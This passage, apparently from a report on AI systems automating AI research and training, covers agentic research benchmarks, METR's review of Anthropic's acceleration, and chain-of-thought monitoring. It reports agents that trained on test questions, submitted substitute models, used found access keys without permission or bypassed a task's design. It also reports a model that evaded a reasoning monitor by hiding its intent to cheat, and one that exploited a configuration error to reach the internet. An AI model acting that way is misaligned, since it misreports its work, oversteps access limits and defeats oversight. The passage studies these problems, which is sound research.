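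The filter also showed that tasks the model never solved were much more often defective, so a designer who keeps unsolved tasks because they look hard may be keeping broken ones.

Office work needs a more elaborate setting, such as a simulated workplace with imitation versions of everyday programs, a request, and a check on what the agent did. The designer has to decide which actions are acceptable as well as which result is correct. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of this kind for Astra, a model then close to release. Each exercise starts just after an automatic reviewer has refused one of the agent's actions. The agent passes if it stops or looks for a safer alternative, and fails if it retries a similar command or gets around the reviewer.

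In the Qwen Team's work, people wrote fewer individual exercises and did more checking of the software that produces them. They also supplied the original repairs, the labels for testing the filter and the standard for a good task. Human work seems to have shifted rather than disappeared, but one company's methods can't show how the total is changing. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that nobody, including the leading laboratories, systematically reports how much of AI development is automated.

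### Eureka: a language model writes the reward

A designer can also ask a language model to write the reward. Ma, Liang and colleagues tried this in 2023 with Eureka, a system for training simulated robots. OpenAI's GPT-4 read the simulator's code and a short description of the task, such as making a robot run, and the loop then went as follows:

1. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions as computer code.
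2. Reinforcement learning trained a separate policy with each one.
3. A success measure, such as the robot's running speed, determined which policy had done best.
4. GPT-4 received that policy's reward code and a summary of how its parts had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions.

After five rounds, Eureka kept the best reward. Its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

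Eureka had an advantage in this comparison because it could try dozens of rewards and keep the one that did best on the same success measure used to judge the results. It still removed a tedious human job, since experts also often adjust rewards by trial and error. But people wrote the success measure. If they had given Eureka the CoastRunners score, it would have searched for the reward that made the boat best at circling for points.

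*The Verification Horizon* goes further by automating part of the search for flaws in a reward during training. The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so the grader has to improve too. The bug-fixing experiment supports this for software tests, because new shortcuts kept appearing after the team closed the known ones. Automatic reviewers can find some of these shortcuts, but they need a standard for what counts as cheating. Better graders solve the problem of checking results, but not the earlier problem of choosing what deserves to be checked, which Chen and colleagues treat separately.

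### Watching runs and stopping them

People also make decisions after training has started. DeepSeek's engineers doubled R1-Zero's maximum answer length late in its run, and Bailey and colleagues rewrote their Guide's instructions after reading the theorems it had approved. AI agents now make some of these choices, including training settings. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), planning was still a minimal part of what coding agents wrote for the company's researchers in August 2026. The company says people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to enlarge, pause or release a system.

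OpenAI used that power twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, which it announced on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The largest planned run stayed on hold longer and restarted on August 28.

The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on October 1, with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

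These pauses show that people could stop the training, but some of it continued. When OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra on August 7, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. Other models received 17% more, which offset about 85% of the reduction, so pausing one model can shift the work to others.

People also rely on software to tell them when to intervene. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, automatic monitors alert the safety, security and research teams to a likely serious violation. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a monitoring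 model can now also order a run to stop without human input. People still write the rules for these systems and decide when training may resume.

Anthropic made a similar decision, though no incident prompted it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards. Smaller research runs continued. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its progress on security was not good enough by January.

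## 2026: AI agents that carry out AI research and training

At OpenAI and Anthropic, people make the decisions to start and stop large training runs, but AI agents do much of the work in between. In most of the systems described so far, a fixed training program changed a model, and people changed the program when something went wrong. By 2026, AI agents were making some of those changes to the program. An agent here is a language model connected to tools that let it write files, run programs and read the results. It edits the code, data or settings used to train a model, starts a training run, reads the score and decides what to try next.

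This puts one loop inside another, as DeepMind's learned update rules did. But DeepMind's outer loop could only adjust numbers in a network that people had designed, while an agent can change anything it can write as code, including the algorithm and the training data.

An outer loop that keeps whatever scores best can select changes that only scored well by chance. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes, none of which makes any real difference, and chance moves each score up or down by about 1 point (one standard deviation). The best of the 100 will on average look about 2.5 points better than the starting version. The agent then keeps that change and reports a gain, even though nothing has improved. Researchers therefore need a test that the agent can't see while it works, and they should run the final version on it only once.

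The outer loop can work on a model or on another agent. A-Evolve-Training ran for four rounds on a model with 30 billion parameters. In AIDE², from the company Weco, one agent spent eight days rewriting another. Rewriting an agent comes closer to recursive self-improvement, but higher scores for the rewritten agent would not be enough to show it. Researchers would have to give the old and new versions the same rewriting job and find that the new one does it better.

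### AlphaEvolve: a one percent saving

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, was a precursor. A person supplies a working program and a second program that scores it. Gemini models propose edits, the scoring program runs each edited version, and the best versions go into the next round of prompts.

One of the programs that Google DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve to improve was part of the software that trains Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces, which made that operation 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, Gemini had helped to speed up the training of its own successors. But the gain was small. If every new generation of the model found another 1% reduction, it would take 69 generations to halve the training time.

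AlphaEvolve also made a model cheaper to train but no more capable, and it worked on a problem that people had chosen because software could score it exactly.

### PostTrainBench: agents that train small models

PostTrainBench, which Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues published in early 2026, gives an agent the whole job of turning a base model into a useful one. The agent receives a small base model, a target test such as the AIME, one H100 graphics chip and 10 hours, but no suggested strategy. It can search the web, collect or generate training data and choose any training method.

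The human baseline is the official version of each model, which its developer trained to follow instructions. These versions averaged 51.1% across the tests, while the best agent's models averaged 23.2%. The developers had far more than the agents' one chip and 10 hours, but they were building general assistants, while each agent had only one test to prepare for. This narrower goal sometimes helped agents beat the official version. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of using software tools, where the official version scored 67%.

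Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a downloaded instruction-trained model in place of their own. Others found access keys for commercial language models and used them without permission to generate training data. The first two methods are reward hacking of the kind METR had seen in o3. The third is different because, although the access was unauthorized, training on the generated data might have produced a better model.

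These results are for agents from early 2026, and later agents may well do better. Even a higher score would not make the experiment recursive, because the agents trained other, much smaller models and did not become better at training in the process.

### Anthropic's agents and the weak teacher

Anthropic tried a research question that people had not already solved. In weak-to-strong supervision, a strong model learns from the answers of a weaker one, which often gets them wrong. Researchers use this as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

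$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained on the weak model's answers} - \text{weak model}}{\text{trained on correct answers} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% after training on correct answers and 75% after training on the weak model's answers, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75.

Two Anthropic researchers first spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. Each copy had its own workspace, shared findings on a common forum, and sent its results to a server that returned a score. The copies' work took about 800 agent hours in total and cost about $18,000.

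The best method still worked well on new mathematics problems, with a PGR of 0.94, but reached only 0.47 on programming problems. Anthropic also tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its regular training software and found no statistically significant improvement. The agents had probably found a method that suited the small models and data sets they were given, which tends to happen when a search tries hundreds of ideas against one score.

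Anthropic's researchers chose the problem, set up the scoring and gave each agent a different starting direction, because agents without one tended to settle on similar ideas. They also had to look for cheating. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the strong model to use it, bypassing the weak teacher. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge and saw which ones worked. The researchers caught these cases and excluded the results. Claude's weights did not change during the experiment, so the agents accumulated findings but did not become better researchers in the sense that recursive self-improvement requires.

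### Research without a score

The server in Anthropic's experiment could score a method within hours. Much of AI research can't be scored this way, because someone has to decide whether a question is interesting, whether an experiment answers it, and whether the evidence is strong enough to publish.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the two papers then judged the agents' research and rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, went similarly.

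Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail, and authors who have answered a question themselves may judge a different answer too harshly. Still, they knew the subject better than most reviewers would. Together with the weak-to-strong experiment, the result suggests that agents are much better at carrying out experiments than at judging an experiment's value. The two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the missing score.

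### How the laboratories rate themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI both published measures of how much research their systems do. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates what share of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work more or less from start to finish while people supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to assign the ratings, and a model may rate the work of similar models too generously. The percentage also depends on how the company divides its work into tasks, since fixing a crashed run and choosing the design of the next model could each count as one.

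In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

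Neither measure directly shows whether research is going faster. A company could hand a quarter of its work to AI and gain little if its staff spent the time saved checking the AI's work. Estimates of the speed-up vary widely, even within one company.

The highest estimates of productivity gains come from Anthropic's staff. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the company's most capable internal model in October 2026 reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company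 by the same amount.

The second reason can be put into numbers. If AI speeds up a fraction $f$ of a project by a factor $s$ and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If a ten-day project consists of five days of writing code and five days of waiting for training runs, coding 12 times as fast shortens it to about 5.4 days, a speed-up of 1.85. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed. An employee could therefore feel 12 times as productive while the company moves only about twice as fast.

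Other evidence points to numbers between these. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, but AI-written code may be worse and more verbose. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion, and Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other human did.

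In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had put the figure much lower. It predicted that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in some detail would say AI had sped up their work by closer to 1.5 times than 4. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, and listed the method's main weakness as people's difficulty in answering complicated questions about quantities accurately. Surveys are easy to run and can address questions that can't be studied in any other way, but they aren't accurate enough to show whether the speedup is 1.5 times or 12.

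### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its findings on November 5. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

METR's report, which thezvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists what Anthropic provided: benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the efficiency of training methods, staff numbers, code statistics, internal surveys, and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on topics agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic specialists in measuring the speed-up met with METR frequently. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information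 altogether.

METR's central estimate is that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The project's contributors did not all agree, and thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

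The main published evidence is a trend in test scores. Anthropic combines its models' results on many benchmarks into one score, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, that score has risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Three of the models in the trend, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, were unreleased and finished training between July and October. Without them, thezvi points out, one could still argue that the scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old pace.

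### A faster trend or one large jump

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a version of that objection even with the unreleased models included. As Rodriguez describes it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord's argument is that Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Allowing for that gain, he argues, the scores show progress about 1.4 times as fast as before, not 1.9.

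Both readings can fit the same scores. Suppose a company's score used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 in the past year. The annual rate may now be 19, or it may be 14, with a single large training run having added the other 5 points. Next year's rise would be 19 points in the first case and, without another such run, 14 in the second.

Ord's figure lies outside METR's confidence interval but inside the wider range of 1.3 to 3 that METR considers plausible. The interval reflects uncertainty in fitting one kind of trend, which can't rule out a different kind. Rodriguez reports that METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out, and that almost every version gave a figure near 2. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, not on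 the test scores. This may be true, but it doesn't help outsiders settle the matter.

The acceleration also looks smaller when Anthropic is compared with other companies. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models were less closely tuned to the benchmarks. If Anthropic was catching up, part of the 1.9 figure would reflect an unusually slow start rather than unusually fast recent progress. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the trend with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

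The index also covers only tasks that software or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat that progress may have sped up less on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. That would fit the pattern across the field, where training has worked best with a dependable grader. But benchmarks can also miss progress. METR notes that mathematics scores have not risen much faster than before, although AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

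### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Even if the doubling were certain, AI might not have caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, the kind that DeepSeek-R1 made widely known. People developed the method for training these models. Test scores can start rising faster because of one good human idea, a hiring spree or a new source of data.

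METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks the other explanations may explain why the acceleration started but can't explain why it has lasted so long. Its best guess is that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it stresses that this number is very uncertain. Taken literally, 80% means that if Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, AI contributes 0.8 of the extra year. Without that contribution, the company would still progress about 1.2 times as fast as before.

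Some of the published support for this figure comes from interviews. One researcher said very promising directions were discovered because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The timing also offers some support, because the trend steepened around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. However, METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since then.

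Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by working alongside people, not by making contributions of its own, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. This can be reconciled with Claude "leading" 26% of the work in August if the work that Claude leads is mostly routine, or if a person checks it closely enough for METR to count it as assistance. According to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

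The acceleration METR describes is therefore close to Clark's "prosaic" version of recursive self-improvement, since each better model helps people build the next one sooner. These gains will keep compounding only if they outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ones. METR looked for limits on algorithms, computing power and data that would stop progress in the next 12 months and found no evidence of significant ones. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the possible limits changed several times as it learned more.

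### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and METR could say that redactions had been made and whether its conclusions depended on them. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, which did depend on the redacted information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate and the analysis of possible limits.

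McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks METR is worried about.

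The safety argument has some force, since a list of the most effective ways to speed up AI research would be useful to every competitor. But withholding the material also serves the company's commercial interest, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it needed protection. METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. Access to the full evidence might not end the disagreement, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to fit the evidence together, and much of it allows more than one interpretation.

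### Anthropic's own estimates and its threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safeguard commitments, includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company reaches it when AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring AI activity inside its development process.

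In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and that its argument did not account for the chance of a substantial acceleration at an earlier stage of automation.

The next risk report, in August, still rated the danger from automated research as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, which could no longer measure further progress. Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers,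 just under that limit. On November 5, along with its main findings, METR published a review of that part of the August report. METR had seen both the public version and a private one, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

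Anthropic also gave estimates in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. They rose within a few weeks:

| Source | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | Less than 2 |
| METR, from Anthropic's private numbers | 1.97 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's November report | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
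| Ord, allowing for a one-off jump | 1.4 |

METR attributes the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 to the newer, unreleased models in its own calculation, so the two numbers reflect different data more than a disagreement. Because some models are unreleased, anyone who watches only the public ones will see an acceleration months after it has begun.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated the same view in a filing for its stock-market listing, based on the current pace of progress and what it expects from its next models. McCandlish had promised on November 5 that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against the policy and what new safety and security measures it is taking. In the filing, as Rodriguez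 describes it, Anthropic says only that it is evaluating the implications.

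## How much of the process people can still follow

METR's staff read the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public and were still unsure how the pieces related to each other. Even the developers of a system that improves through training may not know what it has learned, how it reaches a particular answer, or why training changed it as it did.

Understanding one part of the process doesn't mean understanding the rest. DeepMind's engineers knew AlphaGo Zero's update rule exactly and could have printed every position its search examined, but recognizing the corner sequences it had discovered required knowledge of Go. A language model can write out its reasoning in plain words but may leave out what led to the answer.

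### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol went against conventional teaching and surprised Lee and the commentators. According to an exhibit on Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a player would choose it. The estimate came from a network that had learned to predict the moves of human experts. AlphaGo's search examined the move anyway and found that it led to good positions. People could therefore follow the calculation in detail without understanding what made the move good.

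A low estimate of the chance that a person would play a move doesn't prove that the move is beyond human players. Google DeepMind gives the same figure, 1 in 10,000, for AlphaGo's 37th move in game two and for Lee Sedol's 78th move in game four, which helped him win. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero can't produce such an estimate because their networks never learned what people play. Without it, people lose an easy way to notice when the program departs from human practice.

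### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero's knowledge of chess overlaps a good deal with human knowledge. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in its network, none of which were there before training. Because they searched for human concepts, their method couldn't find any that people don't already know.

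Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for the rest. They explain the method further in a peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, or activations. The researchers represent a concept as a list of weights $v$ that turns these activations into a single score. To find one, they compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines that it rejected, and look for weights that satisfy

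$$v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at step $t$ of the preferred line and the rejected one. Suppose there are only three activations, with values 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 in the preferred line and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.7 in the rejected one. The weights 1, 0, 0 qualify because they give the preferred line the higher score, 0.9 against 0.3. The weights 0, 0, 1 don't qualify because they give it the lower score, 0.5 against 0.7. The method favors lists with few nonzero weights, which keeps each concept simple.

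Many lists of weights that pass this test could be useless or describe something players already know. Schut and colleagues therefore showed examples of each concept to another AI system and kept the concept only if that system learned from them. They also required each concept to contain information specific to AlphaZero's games rather than games between people.

In one of the resulting puzzles, White's queen and rooks threaten Black's weakened king, and most players would capture with a rook and keep attacking. AlphaZero moves its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

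Four top grandmasters, among them current and former world champions, then worked through 36 to 48 puzzles each. They first solved some alone, then studied AlphaZero's moves in others, and finally tried new ones. Schut and colleagues measured how often their choices matched AlphaZero's:

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's moves | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
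| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each percentage is based on only 12 to 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain is a single puzzle. The players may also have become used to this kind of puzzle. Still, the result is decent evidence that people can learn some of what a program discovered on its own. The grandmasters learned from examples because the researchers found the concepts hard to name without oversimplifying them.

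The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could recover. The researchers discarded any concept that the other AI system couldn't learn, and their method detects only concepts that a weighted sum can express. Chess is also a favorable case, because AlphaZero's search shows which plans are better and centuries of recorded games show what people already know.

### Why outcome rewards ignore the reasoning

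AlphaZero does not explain its moves. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, which seems to make them much easier to follow. This works only if the text is readable and faithful, where faithful means that it reflects what led to the answer.

Rewarding only outcomes doesn't encourage a model to write reasoning that is readable or faithful to how it reached its answer. R1-Zero's reward ignored the reasoning itself, so it didn't penalize the model for mixing English and Chinese. DeepSeek later added a reward for using one language, which made the text easier to read but couldn't make the reasoning more faithful.

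A model could also guess an answer from a familiar pattern and then write a tidy derivation that ends with it. It would receive the same reward as if the derivation had produced the answer. STaR trained its model on some explanations that the model had written after seeing the correct answer.

Chains of thought are still often informative because hard problems take more steps than a model can complete without writing down intermediate results. They become less informative as models learn to do more steps without writing.

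### What happened when OpenAI penalized bad intentions

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat on the tests. The model often wrote down its intention to cheat first, so a second model that read its chain of thought detected much more of the cheating than one that saw only its actions. The researchers also tried lowering the model's reward when it wrote that it planned to cheat.

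The researchers then made the second model's verdict part of the reward. With enough of this training, the first model kept cheating but stopped writing that it intended to, so the second model could no longer detect the cheating from what the first wrote.

The way the reward is calculated explains why. Suppose a model gains 1 point for passing the tests and loses 1 point for stating an intention to cheat. On a task it can't solve honestly, an honest attempt scores 0, and so does cheating with a stated plan. Cheating without a stated plan scores 1, because the penalty meant to discourage cheating applies only to what the monitor can read.

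Baker and colleagues therefore advised against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought. In practice, graders see the final answer, the test results or the actions, but not the reasoning. A separate monitor may read the reasoning as long as its verdicts go to people and don't affect the reward. If it finds cheating, engineers can repair the scoring software, as METR suggested. The Qwen Team's monitor did lower rewards, but it checked commands, files and network requests.

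This separation is hard to maintain perfectly. If developers repeatedly discard training runs in which the monitor raises alarms, they select for runs that raise none, even though no grader has read the reasoning. In mid-2025, Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to a Gizmodo article a year later.

### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

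OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company acknowledged that Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to tell what Astra has done from the material the monitor is allowed to see.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the company measured it. Astra performs a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the monitor, answers a question about it. For example, did Astra cheat on a programming problem, or did a hint in the prompt change its answer? OpenAI knows the correct verdict and scores the monitor with

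$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor detects, and TNR is the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything detects all the real cases but scores 0, because it clears none of the innocent ones.

| What the monitor sees | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
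| Chain of thought | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and final answers | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline in the first row occurs because Astra writes shorter chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often writes almost none, which leaves the monitor with less evidence. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, most of the gap between the two models disappeared for longer chains.

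In some tests, the chain of thought was readable but did not faithfully reflect what influenced the answer. In a set of health questions, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a reason that looked independent of it. Astra's final answers acknowledged this influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, which partly explains the improvement in the second row. Some of the other differences came from mistakes by the monitor or flaws in the tests, so the averages are only a rough guide.

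OpenAI also tested how well the models can control the form of their reasoning by adding instructions about the chain of thought to ordinary benchmark questions, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. In one case, Astra alternated capital and small letters throughout a physics calculation and still reached the right answer. This skill is harmless in itself, but the more a model can shape its reasoning text, the less people can reliably learn from that text about how the model reached its answer.

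Unlike in earlier models, this control increased especially during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI does not yet know why. The company is "fairly confident" that no significant pressure came from graders reading the chain of thought. If that is right, keeping the reasoning away from graders wasn't enough to preserve monitorability. OpenAI found that as this control increased, so did the ability to solve tasks without any written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute suggests that the tasks Astra can handle this way may have become about ten times longer.

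OpenAI is also quite confident that changes in Astra's architecture, the design of its network, did not cause the increase in control. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before producing the next word, so the model can do more of its work without text. Fortune (2026) reports that several outside safety experts feared other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organization AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorable reasoning.

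OpenAI released Astra because other tests found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. The company says it will not let monitoring decline further beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it has not said what the limit is. It is studying alternatives, including monitoring a model's activations directly. Schut and colleagues also worked with activations, but they had months to study a fixed program, while a monitor has to keep up with a model in use.

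### Traits that pass from one round to the next

Explaining why training changed a model is even harder when the model writes its own training data. While inventing a practice problem, the Llama version of Absolute Zero wrote that its aim was to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues published the output as a warning and called it an "uh-oh moment".

People can read the sentence easily, but it is hard to tell why the model wrote it. The proposer received a higher reward for problems that the solver usually failed, so the remark may just be an exaggerated version of its assignment. It may also echo science fiction in the base model's training text, or self-play may have made such remarks more common. One sample isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Developers could give the same prompt thousands of times to the base model and to copies saved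 during training, and count how often similar remarks appear. A learned update rule such as Disco57 would make the cause even harder to trace, because the rule is itself a neural network rather than a formula that people can read.

Even people who can read all of a model's training data may not be able to tell what the model will learn from it. In a typical experiment from *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025), researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. Software removes anything that isn't a number, and a "student" model trains on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student then names cats more often than it did before training.

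The trait transferred only when the teacher and student shared a base model. In that case, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers tends to move the student's parameters towards the teacher's, including ones that affect unrelated behavior. In a different base model, the same parameters have different functions, so the trait doesn't transfer.

Self-training loops usually meet this condition, because successive versions of one model write the data and learn from it. DeepSeek-R1, for example, trained on solutions from its own earlier versions. Developers who notice a bad habit in one version could delete every visible example of it from the data and still pass the habit on to the next. By contrast, when ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins spread to later models, anyone could have found the mentions with a text search.

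Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the danger is smaller than it seems. LoRA is a cheap training method that leaves a model's original weights $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables of numbers:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ sets the size of $B$ and $A$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. For a 4,096-by-4,096 table of weights, training at rank 8 adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

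Nief and colleagues gave a Qwen teacher model a preference for wolves and measured how often the student model mentioned wolves when asked about animals. Before training, the student did so in 8.9% of answers.

| LoRA rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention wolves | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

The effect peaked at a middle rank and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. At rank 32, the figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when they left out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

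This makes subliminal learning less likely to be a problem in large training runs that adjust every weight. Calling it an artifact may still be too strong, because Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results with OpenAI models, and OpenAI does not publish how its training service works. Another reason for caution is that Nief and colleagues worked mainly with small models.

In one case, researchers traced part of the mechanism behind a trained trait. Switching off the trained changes at the single word "Qwen" in the opening instruction removed most of the effect. People can sometimes work out afterwards what training did inside a model, although these researchers already knew which trait to look for.

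### Logs, code and test results

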